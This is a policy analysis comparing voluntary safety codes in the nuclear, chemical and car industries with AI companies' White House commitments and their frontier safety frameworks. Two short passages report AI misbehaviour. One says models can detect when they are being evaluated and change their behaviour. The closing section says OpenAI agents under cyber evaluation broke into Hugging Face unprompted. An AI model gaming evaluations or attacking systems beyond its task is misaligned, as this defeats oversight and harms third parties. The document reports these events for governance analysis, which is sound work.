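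Secrecy was another drawback. INPO gave its evaluation reports to its members and the mutual insurer, but NRC inspectors could only read them, not take copies. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC chose not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry in confidence, so the public may never have heard of the problems. INPO officials told GAO's auditors that wider distribution would make plant staff less candid and encourage utilities to aim for the legal minimum. GAO still recommended that the NRC publish its notices. Confidentiality probably helps competitors admit their mistakes to each other, but it is only acceptable if a public authority can also see the results.

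Over INPO's first thirty years, emergency reactor shutdowns became much rarer. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed, because every operator belonged to it, so nobody can compare members with non-members, and because the government tightened its own regulation after 1979. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has complained that INPO did not inspect some plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether an industry-funded organisation can be impartial.

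Even if INPO deserves most of the credit, it worked alongside a system in which no American utility could run a commercial reactor without a licence. Its record is good evidence that peer inspection can improve on government regulation, but it provides little evidence about whether peer inspection could replace it.

### Chemical manufacturers and Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tried a code without outside inspectors or effective penalties. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, and industry polls found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade association, adopted the code, called Responsible Care, and made it a condition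 of membership.

Responsible Care contained ten principles and six codes, with over 100 management practices between them. The codes prescribed processes but set no performance levels. One required the "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying by how much, and King and Lenox note that a firm could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had not expelled anyone for failing to meet the requirements. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's control was weak partly because of antitrust law.

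King and Lenox were able to test the programme because factories above a certain size had to report their toxic emissions to the federal government, whether or not they belonged to it. Their data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. In 1990, 130 of the firms were members, rising to 160 by 1996. Members owned about a third of the facilities. The comparison had four steps:

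1. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that one pound of the most dangerous counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
2. For each narrow sector and each year, they estimated how much a facility of a given size would normally emit.
3. They scored every facility by how far its emissions lay above or below that estimate, and averaged the scores across each firm.
4. They compared the yearly improvement of members with that of non-members, allowing for size, starting level of pollution, type of business and how well known the firm was.

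Firms that polluted more than others of their size and sector were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. Large firms, firms with well-known names, and firms in dirtier sectors were also more likely to belong. This fits the theory of adverse selection, but it doesn't prove that the dirtier firms joined to deflect criticism, since they may also have had the most to learn. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms rushed to join later or that clean ones left.

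The main result concerns how quickly members improved after 1990. A negative estimate means that they improved more slowly than non-members.

| Comparison | Estimated effect of membership | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Firms, basic model | −0.045 | 0.014 |
| Firms, with fixed effects | −0.070 | 0.040 |
| Facilities, basic model | −0.021 | 0.008 |
| Facilities, with fixed effects | −0.009 | 0.021 |

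In the basic models, members improved more slowly than non-members, and the difference was statistically significant. For firms it was modest, about a ninth of the standard deviation of yearly improvement. Adding fixed effects removes permanent differences between firms, such as unusual products that happen to be dirty. The estimates then remain negative but are no longer statistically significant. However, this test has little power because it uses only the few firms that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that the programme did not speed up its members' improvement than that it slowed them down.

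A second comparison covers total emissions before and after the programme began. In the basic model for firms, non-members' yearly rate of emissions reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by about 2. For facilities the figures are about 13 and 6, so members look somewhat better at that level. King and Lenox suggest that non-members may have improved more because Responsible Care drew critical attention to them. If so, the programme may have helped to reduce pollution, though not in the way its founders intended.

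The study has other limits. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. The basic model for firms explains only about 7 per cent of the variation in yearly improvement. The codes also covered more than emissions, and members may have done better at preparing for accidents or managing their suppliers. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so an observer who saw only the members' progress could easily have concluded that the code was working.

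Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied which organisations keep their commitments to self-regulate. Those with a poor record of compliance were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can make use of an organisation's own wish to behave well, but cannot replace traditional enforcement by deterrence. Together with King and Lenox's evidence on membership, this suggests that the firms that most need to improve may be the keenest to sign voluntary codes and the least likely to comply with them.

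By 2002, Responsible Care had replaced its old codes with a new management system and had a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to an industry reply in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later said in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from non-governmental organisations or the threat of government regulation, evaluate compliance impartially, and have forums where members can revise the rules. He also cites a federal government report that says his research with Lenox directly helped Responsible Care achieve its promise. If the report is right, this voluntary code improved partly because a compulsory reporting law had let outsiders discover its faults.

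### European carmakers and the 140-gram promise

The European carmakers' promise was much easier to check. In 1998 their association, ACEA, promised that the average new car its members sold in the EU would emit no more than 140 grams of carbon dioxide (CO2) per kilometre by 2008. DieselNet's *EU*, an online summary of the agreement, gives the 1995 average as 186 grams, so this meant a cut of about 25 per cent. The Japanese and Korean associations, JAMA and KAMA, promised the same level by 2009. Members of the three associations sold about 90 per cent of new vehicles in the EU.

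The carmakers made these promises to avoid EU legislation, as IEMA's *Carmakers under pressure to speed up CO2 cuts* (2005) reported at a time when the German government in particular was pressing for further cuts. The European Commission published a progress report every year. Its final evaluation, the European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach to reduce CO2* (2010), gives these averages in grams per kilometre:

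| Association | Date for reaching 140 | 2000 | 2004 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACEA (Europe) | 2008 | 169.2 | 160.7 | 159.7 | 157.0 | 152.3 | 145.1 |
| JAMA (Japan) | 2009 | 179.6 | 169.7 | 161.4 | 159.5 | 153.7 | 142.6 |
| KAMA (Korea) | 2009 | 184.2 | 167.5 | 164.3 | 161.1 | 151.5 | 141.8 |

ACEA missed its target by 12.3 grams, achieving a little under three quarters of the promised cut, and was still 5.1 grams above the target a year later. JAMA and KAMA came very close to theirs. The promise may have helped, since emissions fell, but nobody knows how far they would have fallen without it.

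ACEA's members had committed to meeting the target collectively, so no single carmaker was responsible for missing it and each could blame the others. A company with a tenth of the association's sales that reduced its own average by 10 grams would have lowered the association's by only 1 gram. It would have paid the full cost of the better engines or smaller cars, while the whole industry shared the benefit of avoiding legislation.

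Progress was slowest in the middle of the period, when ACEA's average fell by only 1 gram in two years. It then fell by almost 12 grams between 2007 and 2009. Transport & Environment's *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), a report by an environmental campaign group, argues that the industry's failure was already clear by 2006 and led directly to the binding targets. The Commission announced its new strategy, including legislation, in February 2007. According to Transport & Environment, carmakers then brought out more fuel-saving models in reaction to the coming law, record oil prices and new taxes based on CO2 emissions. The financial crisis also changed what people bought. The timing is consistent with carmakers acting once they believed the threat of legislation, but the figures don't show how much of the fall was due to the law rather than the other causes.

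The EU adopted the law in April 2009. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) record progress towards 140 grams, but cite the Commission's finding that the EU would miss its further objective of 120 grams by 2012 without more measures. The new limit of 130 grams applied to 65 per cent of new cars in 2012 and to all of them only from 2015, though the European Parliament's summary of the final act, *Emission performance standards for new passenger cars* (2009), gives the date as 2012.

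The statutory backstop therefore arrived eleven years after the promise and took full effect six years after that. It was also fairly lenient at first. The Commission calculated that the European fleet as a whole already met the 2012 requirement in 2009. A longer-term target of 95 grams for 2020 was supposed to make up for the delay. For gradual pollution, such a delay means more emissions and higher costs later, but it would be much worse for a risk that could lead to a sudden disaster.

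### Six conditions for a voluntary code

The three cases and the two-firm game suggest six conditions for a code that is meant to control a serious risk.

1. Full coverage of the firms that matter. A firm outside the code can cause the harm itself, and it can also tempt members to break the code by taking their customers.
2. Specific promises. They must bind each firm individually. The carmakers' target was precise to the gram, but it belonged to an association.
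3. Independent checking. The checker should not depend on the firm for a good result, and should examine the product as well as the paperwork. NRC inspectors who reviewed management controls at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in 1984 did not detect the potential for later equipment failures, and the agency then moved to inspections that began with the safety systems themselves.
4. A cost for breach. The expected loss has to exceed what the firm gains by breaking the code.
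5. A credible statutory backstop. If the law is not yet in force, legislators must be able to pass it soon enough to matter, and firms must believe that they will.
6. Failures that can be survived and learned from. The first serious breach must not do irreparable damage, and someone must find out what went wrong and change the rules.

Specific promises, independent checking and consequences for breach work only in combination. A firm that has promised nothing definite cannot clearly be in breach, an undetected breach has no consequences for the firm, and even a detected one may have none. For example, the Commission knew the carmakers' emissions to a tenth of a gram but had no means of penalizing any individual carmaker.

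The regulation of coal ash, a toxic waste from power stations, is an example of the danger Fathom described, that self-regulation weakens support for binding rules. American electric utilities that had opposed rules on the ash promised instead to follow a voluntary action plan. The US Environmental Protection Agency then stepped back from regulating the waste, which removed the threat that might have made the utilities keep their promise. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

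| Condition | Nuclear operators (INPO) | Chemical manufacturers (Responsible Care, to 1996) | European carmakers (ACEA, 1998 to 2008) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full coverage | Met: every operator belonged | Partly met: most output by volume, but about a third of facilities | Largely met: about 90 per cent of EU sales, with the Japanese and Korean associations |
| Specific promises | Met: INPO graded each plant against its objectives | Not met: processes without performance levels | Partly met: an exact target, but none for each firm |
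| Independent checking | Largely met: staff from other utilities, and the NRC's own inspectors | Not met: firms assessed themselves | Met: a standard test and yearly Commission reports |
| Cost for breach | Met: premiums, peer pressure and jobs | Not met in practice: no expulsions | Not met: no penalty for any one firm |
| Credible backstop | Met: the NRC could fine or close a plant | Largely unmet: environmental law applied, but nothing enforced the code | Partly met: a real threat that took eleven years to become law |
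| Survivable failures | Partly met: the industry learned from a contained accident, but a worse one was possible | Partly met: slow pollution gave time to learn, but another Bhopal was possible | Met: the EU could respond to a missed target with a law |

Of the three industries, only nuclear power met all six conditions at least in part, and only nuclear power has a strong claim to success. Three cases are too few to show that all six conditions are necessary, or how much each contributes. The Japanese and Korean carmakers almost reached their targets although they faced no greater penalty than their European competitors, so a code that lacks a condition does not always fail badly.

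### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Frontier AI resembles the nuclear industry more than the chemical industry in having few firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American frontier firms, compared with the 26 utilities in INPO and the 1,500 firms in King and Lenox's data. A small group can negotiate more easily, and its members can watch each other. Frontier developers may also feel that an accident caused by one of them would threaten the reputation of them all.

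Competition makes the comparison with INPO much less favourable. American nuclear operators gained little from finishing an inspection sooner than their neighbours, whereas an AI developer that releases a model a few months early may win customers and investors. In the two-firm game, that advantage raises the payoff for breaking the code while the rival keeps it. If that payoff were 16 instead of 12, an expected penalty of 3 would no longer deter the firm, which would earn 13 by breaking the code and 10 by keeping it.

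Peer inspection would also be harder to arrange. A nuclear engineer who spends two weeks at another company's plant sees mostly familiar equipment, but an AI researcher on loan from a competitor might see training methods that the host has spent billions of dollars developing. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a senior US official raised the same concern about creating a body like INPO for offshore drilling, where companies guard their technology more closely than nuclear operators do. Specialist auditors who do not work for any developer could reduce the problem, but they might know less than the people they inspect.

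The chemical and car industries had measurements that AI lacks. A laboratory can measure how much CO2 a car emits under a standard test, and a factory can report how many pounds of a chemical it releases. There is no comparable unit for how dangerous a model is. King and Lenox studied one of the most closely measured industries in a country with elaborate reporting rules, and they warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. If AI developers kept their promises no better than chemical firms did, outsiders might not be able to tell.

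AI also changes faster than these industries did. INPO's two-year inspection cycle suited reactors of a few known designs that run for decades, but an AI developer may release several new models within two years. After almost a decade of yearly reports, the EU took about two more years to go from announcing its car legislation to adopting it. The threat of an AI law passed that slowly may not deter a firm that expects to have trained its next generation of models before the law takes effect. A law already in force, even a very general one, would be a more credible backstop.

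The nuclear and chemical industries organised themselves only after disasters. Three Mile Island frightened utilities into accepting inspections by their peers, and after Bhopal, chemical companies came to believe they would share the blame for each other's mistakes. A code for frontier AI would have to secure the same cooperation before an accident to prevent harms on the scale that worries regulators.

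## The 2023 White House commitments and how far companies kept them

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. These were American AI developers' first joint safety promises to a government, and no disaster like Three Mile Island or Bhopal had prompted them. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

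### What the companies promised

The commitments themselves, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, take up about three pages. The companies promised to:

1. red-team their models, which means attacking them on purpose to find dangerous behaviour, using both their own staff and independent experts;
2. work toward sharing information about risks with each other and with governments;
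3. protect unreleased model weights from hackers and from their own employees;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws, for example through "bug bounties";
5. help users recognise AI-generated images, video and sound, for example with watermarks;
6. publish a report on each significant new model, covering its capabilities, its limitations and the results of safety tests;
7. give priority to research on risks to society, such as bias and the loss of privacy;
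8. develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, and support education about AI.

The red-teaming promise, one of the more detailed, listed five areas for testers to examine: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; a model's use of tools and physical systems; its ability to copy itself; and societal risks such as discrimination.

Promises about particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which then included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, this allowed a company to release a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without red-teaming it. Wang and colleagues report that the September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. That brought in developers who were still catching up, but it also applied the promises to models that added little to what was already available.

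Laws to back up the voluntary commitments were part of the plan from the beginning. The companies intended their promises to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The White House called them only a first step towards binding obligations, and the American public radio station WYSU (2023) reported that people saw the September pledges as a "bridge" to government action.

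The companies agreed to publish reports about their models, but not about whether they were keeping the commitments. The White House assigned nobody to check and set no penalty for a breach.

The commitments also left out some of the most important decisions. Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, that the companies had not said how red-teaming results would affect whether they released a model, or when they would let anyone download its weights. Even perfect compliance would therefore not have shown that the models were safe, because a developer could find that its model helped testers plan a biological attack, release it anyway, and arguably still have kept all eight promises.

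### How sixteen companies scored

Wang and colleagues carried out the most thorough check of the commitments. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoting the original wording. A company scored 1 on an indicator if it had published enough evidence that it was doing what it had promised, and 0 otherwise. They counted only what the companies themselves had made public by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

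The researchers began with each company's technical reports, policies and blog posts, used an AI search service to look for more, and read the results themselves. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each decision. The whole team discussed any disagreements. Where an indicator concerned a specific model, they judged the company's flagship model, such as OpenAI's o1.

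The average score was 52 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent. The averages for the eight commitments varied even more than those figures suggest:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% |
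| Reporting of flaws by outsiders | 2 | 34% |
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

The 92 per cent average for watermarking is misleading because half of the companies had no flagship model that produced images or sound, and Wang and colleagues gave them full marks by default. The other eight companies averaged 84 per cent, which is still the best result for any commitment. Without the watermarking indicators, the overall average would fall to about 47 per cent.

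Eleven companies scored zero on the security of model weights, but some of those zeros mean little. Palantir mostly builds products on other companies' models, so the detailed tables instead give it full marks by default. This leaves ten companies at zero and raises the average for weight security to 23 per cent. It also slightly raises the average across all commitments, which helps to explain the figure of 53.3 per cent in the results section. Meta also scored zero, but it lets anyone download some of its most advanced models, and the weights of those models need protection only until their release.

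### One indicator, from promise to score

In the third commitment, companies promised a "robust insider threat detection program", meaning a system for noticing when an employee might steal or leak a model. Wang and colleagues turned this into a yes-or-no question of whether the company has published evidence that it runs such a programme for its models or AI services.

Only Anthropic received the point, because its safety framework mentioned an insider risk programme as part of its security standard. The scorers found no clear indication that Google had a programme covering its Gemini models. IBM sells related security services and Salesforce offers insider threat detection, but neither had made clear that it used these services to protect its own models.

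OpenAI also scored zero, with the comment "No evidence found". The reference beside it is a 2024 article headlined "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees". The article suggests that OpenAI was doing something about insider threats, but the study's rules did not allow points to be awarded on the basis of a press report.

Most of the 14 companies other than Anthropic and Palantir probably had some means of detecting disloyal employees and chose not to describe it, perhaps because a description would help a thief. But an outsider cannot tell which companies had a robust programme, a weak one or none at all. Similarly, Anthropic's point shows only that the company had put a programme into its published policy, not that the programme would catch anyone.

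### What a low score can show

Wang and colleagues accept that a company may have kept a promise without publishing evidence. Some companies may also lack the authority to disclose what they have shared with governments or other companies. Wang and colleagues still think public evidence is a fair test, because the commitments were public and the companies had spoken in favour of transparency. Scoring only what companies publish also lets each company control its own score. On weight security, at least one company met every indicator, so Wang and colleagues believe the others could disclose more without putting their models at risk.

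This defence is most convincing where the companies had promised to publish. Wang and colleagues say that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, includes such a promise, but the first also includes one to disclose red-teaming and safety procedures. Under these two commitments, publishing nothing is close to a breach in itself. They account for ten of the 30 indicators, and the companies earned about 56 per cent of the available points on them, only slightly above the overall average. The poor results are therefore not just due to judging companies on information they had never agreed to release.

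Even on those ten indicators, some zeros reflect a strict reading. OpenAI's report on o1 described several safety problems, but the scorers gave it no point for reporting limitations because they wanted a more comprehensive account of what the model could not do. Google did not get the point for covering every area of red-teaming because its report did not deal with tool use. Anthropic got that point, but the scorers' explanation lists national security, weapons, and trust and safety, and does not mention tool use either. Other readers of the same documents could have scored Google and Anthropic differently.

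The scorers' initial answers matched in 363 of the 480 cases, or 76 per cent, while two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues blamed much of the disagreement on vague wording. In the seventh commitment, for instance, companies agreed to advance privacy and protect children without saying how or by how much.

Vague promises probably raised some scores. When a promise was unclear, the scorers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some sexual exploitation. Cohere and Stability AI each earned the point for external red-teaming by taking part in the same public challenge, even though the promise was to test every major release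 within scope.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6 per cent. An extra two months is unlikely to explain the gap of 24 percentage points, because both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off date. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. Apple's score of 13 per cent is hard to compare with the others because the company had only five months.

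Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* is an earlier check, written a year after the announcement. It quotes the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, who thought that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the commitments mention. Meta replied that it did test for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

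The two assessments disagree on whether OpenAI's bug bounty covered problems with the models themselves. Stein-Perlman said that it did not, whereas Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points for outside reporting and wrote that the company had expanded the bounty to include such problems. They may have had different kinds of model problem in mind, or the programme may have changed between the two checks. Even with a public programme at a closely watched company, two careful observers disagreed about whether a fairly simple promise had been kept. Stein-Perlman thought the commitment's wording so loose that even a bounty that left out many model problems arguably complied.

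Transformer also cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into a single week. According to a whistleblower, staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. A study of published documents is unlikely to reveal this, since a company can issue a full report on rushed tests. Public evidence can therefore make a company look better than it is, as well as worse.

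### What the commitments changed

Five days after the seven companies made their promises, four of them (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) founded an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, to share safety practices and support standard tests of dangerous capabilities. Ee and O'Brien thought that the White House's support for information sharing might also ease companies' fear that antitrust law would prevent them from cooperating on safety. Amazon and Meta joined the forum in May 2024, and it has since published technical reports on how to assess capabilities and put safety frameworks into practice.

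The forum's six members at the end of 2024 were the six highest scorers, averaging 74 per cent compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. Wang and colleagues accepted membership as evidence of sharing information about risks, which could earn a company two of the 30 points. That explains at most 7 of the 34 percentage points between the groups. The rest may have little to do with the forum, since its members are large or specialised developers with more safety work to report. They are also the first seven signatories minus Inflection, so the study cannot separate the effect of joining the forum from that of signing early.

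Red-teaming had become fairly common among the signatories by the end of 2024. Seven of the 16 had published evidence of internal red-teaming that satisfied the scorers, and eight had done so for external red-teaming. OpenAI and Anthropic had also agreed to give the US government's AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release. MIT Technology Review questioned the first seven companies after a year and heard back from six. It also found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on information sharing, outside reporting and public reporting.

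Nobody knows how much of this the commitments caused. Four competitors are unlikely to have created a joint organisation in five days, so they had probably begun planning the forum before the announcement. Wang and colleagues searched for anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, so companies may have earned some points for work they did before signing. They also had no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that never signed, whereas King and Lenox had both comparisons for the chemical industry.

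Better records would have helped show whether companies kept their commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did to meet each promise and which of those actions they would not have taken otherwise. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its actions to its commitments. The page makes the company's claims easier to check, but it is still Anthropic's own account.

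Supporters of the commitments value them partly as preparation for later rules. Several people told Transformer that voluntary promises were quicker and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see possible policies in action. Amazon's vice-president for public policy said the commitments had become a foundation for the company's work with governments around the world. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, thought voluntary testing could not be enough forever and that the industry would eventually need "external assessments with teeth".

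### After the change of administration

The next administration rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI but, as Wang and colleagues note, did not undo the companies' commitments. These had never depended on the order. However, the officials who had negotiated them and said they would keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities were no longer in office.

In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice (2025), a research and advocacy institute at New York University, emailed Amazon to ask what progress it had made on the White House commitments and on a separate accord about elections, for a planned report on all the signatories. Such requests from outsiders can embarrass a company, but they do not oblige it to answer.

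It is also unclear whether the promises still apply. The companies meant them to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, but did not say whether a state or foreign law would count, or what would happen if a law covered only some of the eight promises. For example, a company could argue that California's SB 53 has replaced its promises on safety testing, and nobody is responsible for deciding whether it is right.

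The commitments met the coverage condition best of the six conditions for a voluntary code. The signatories included most of the leading American developers, though not xAI or any Chinese company. Few of the promises were specific enough for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them. Independent checking was limited to what researchers and journalists could do with public information, and a company that broke a promise risked only its reputation. The backstop was credible in 2023, when the administration was openly preparing binding measures, but much less so after its successor rescinded the executive order.

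There was some progress on the last condition, learning from failures. In 2024, a separate set of White House commitments on sexual images made or shared without consent gave Meta and Microsoft different duties to match the platforms they run. Wang and colleagues recommend this kind of tailoring.

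## Companies' own safety frameworks since the 2024 Seoul summit

The White House commitments did not specify what a developer should do if its tests revealed a serious danger. In May 2024, ten months after the first companies made those commitments, sixteen developers agreed to decide this in advance. Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul, each developer would publish its decisions in a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

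### What the companies promised in Seoul

Each company would set its own limits. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an archive of AI policy documents, a framework had to do four things:

1. Define thresholds. The company states when a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate precautions, explains how it chose that point, and gives specific examples.
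2. Provide for testing. The company assesses the risk before it deploys a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
3. Describe the safeguards that will keep the risk below the thresholds, such as changes to the model's behaviour and better protection of unreleased weights.
4. Explain what happens at a threshold. The company continues only if it judges that the remaining risk stays below the limit. If no precaution can achieve that, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.

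The last promise went well beyond the White House commitments, and the Seoul agreement also covered more of the industry. Its signatories included xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, but not DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. The UK government's page for the agreement, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), listed more signatories by February 2025.

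The wording gave companies wide discretion. They set their own thresholds, consulting their governments "as appropriate", and a company that set a very high threshold would hardly ever have to stop. They could withhold commercially sensitive information if disclosing it would do disproportionate harm. Their approach to the commitments could also "evolve in the future", as long as they explained the change publicly. A company could arguably use this clause to weaken its promise to stop and still claim to be honouring the agreement.

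There was already some reason to doubt such promises. At the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers had agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute pre-release access.

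### Which companies delivered

Most of the large developers published a safety framework by the deadline or soon after. The March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the frameworks of twelve companies, ten of which were original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The *International AI Safety Report* found that the number of companies with a framework more than doubled during 2025, so several of these signatories probably wrote theirs because of the deadline.

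METR's comparison did not include the other six original signatories: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Some may have had general policies on responsible AI, but these were not what they had promised. The gaps differ in importance, since Inflection had lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024, whereas Mistral and Zhipu were still releasing new models.

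xAI met the deadline only with a draft. It promised a final version within three months and missed that date too, as TechCrunch reported in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (2025). The final version came out in August 2025. xAI paid no penalty for the delay beyond some bad press.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent, so even the highest scorer could have improved substantially by doing what its competitors already did. Almost no company quantified the risk it would tolerate or stated which capabilities would make it pause development, although the Seoul commitments included setting thresholds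 that could be checked for breaches.

### How OpenAI's framework works

OpenAI calls its framework the *Preparedness Framework*. The version of April 2025 covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It is meant to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The procedure has four steps:

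1. Capability threshold. Each type of risk has two levels. A model reaches "High" if it could make an existing route to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" if it could open up a new one.
2. Test. Staff start with automated tests that are quick to repeat. If the results suggest that a model may be near a threshold, they carry out slower studies, for instance with outside experts.
3. Required safeguard. A High model needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before release. A Critical model needs them during development as well, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified what they should be.
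4. Decision. A group of OpenAI employees, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

Suppose a new model answers written questions about viruses as well as specialists do. It still might not be able to help an amateur make a weapon, so OpenAI arranges a study with experts. If they conclude that it would give an amateur meaningful help, the company classifies the model as High capability. It then adds filters that block dangerous requests, watches for suspicious accounts and tightens security around the model's weights. Testers try to bypass the filters, and the Safety Advisory Group considers whether they succeeded too often.

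Applying a framework requires judgement at each step, because neither "meaningful help" nor a "sufficient" reduction in risk has a unit of measurement. A model may also behave well in a test but worse in use, since recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour (Rost, 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*). A developer can't rule this out simply by publishing more of its results.

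Everyone with a formal role in the decision works for OpenAI or sits on its board. They may still decide well, but the people who weigh the danger of a release also have an interest in its success. The nuclear operators in INPO had a similar interest in running their plants, but inspectors from outside each company graded them.

### How the promises became conditional

Companies can change their safety frameworks because they write them themselves. A new clause in OpenAI's 2025 version allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

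The argument for this clause is that OpenAI's restraint protects fewer people once an equally dangerous model is available elsewhere. If anyone can get help with a cyberattack from a competitor's model, blocking the same request mainly sends the user to the competitor. But a second unsafe model can still add to the danger, because it may reach more users or have different weaknesses. OpenAI would be losing customers to the other developer while judging whether the added risk was meaningful.

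Anthropic made a larger change to its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Since 2023 the policy had included a pledge to pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unconditional pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published plans for safety work and regular reports on risk.

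A company that stops alone may hand the lead to less careful developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has long reasoned this way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, and that Anthropic therefore tries to build it carefully and still succeed commercially. On this view, an unconditional pledge to pause could make the world less safe if it caused the most careful developer to stop.

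Critics reply that the exception covers the situation the pledge was meant to address. Companies are most tempted to cut corners in a close race, when none has a significant lead. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a September 2026 commentary by Alberto, describes the frontier as dominated by two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. If each promises to be careful only while it is comfortably ahead or while the other is careful too, the promises do little to change the incentives in the two-firm game, because the code itself allows either company to drop its precautions.

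Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz writes that he can find no explanation of how the company would recognise that point, or why outsiders should expect it to act. He adds that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to satisfy California's SB 53 while keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy, which suggests to him that a company may treat the legal document as a formality.

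### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for cyber capabilities broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Nobody had asked these agents to attack Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them.

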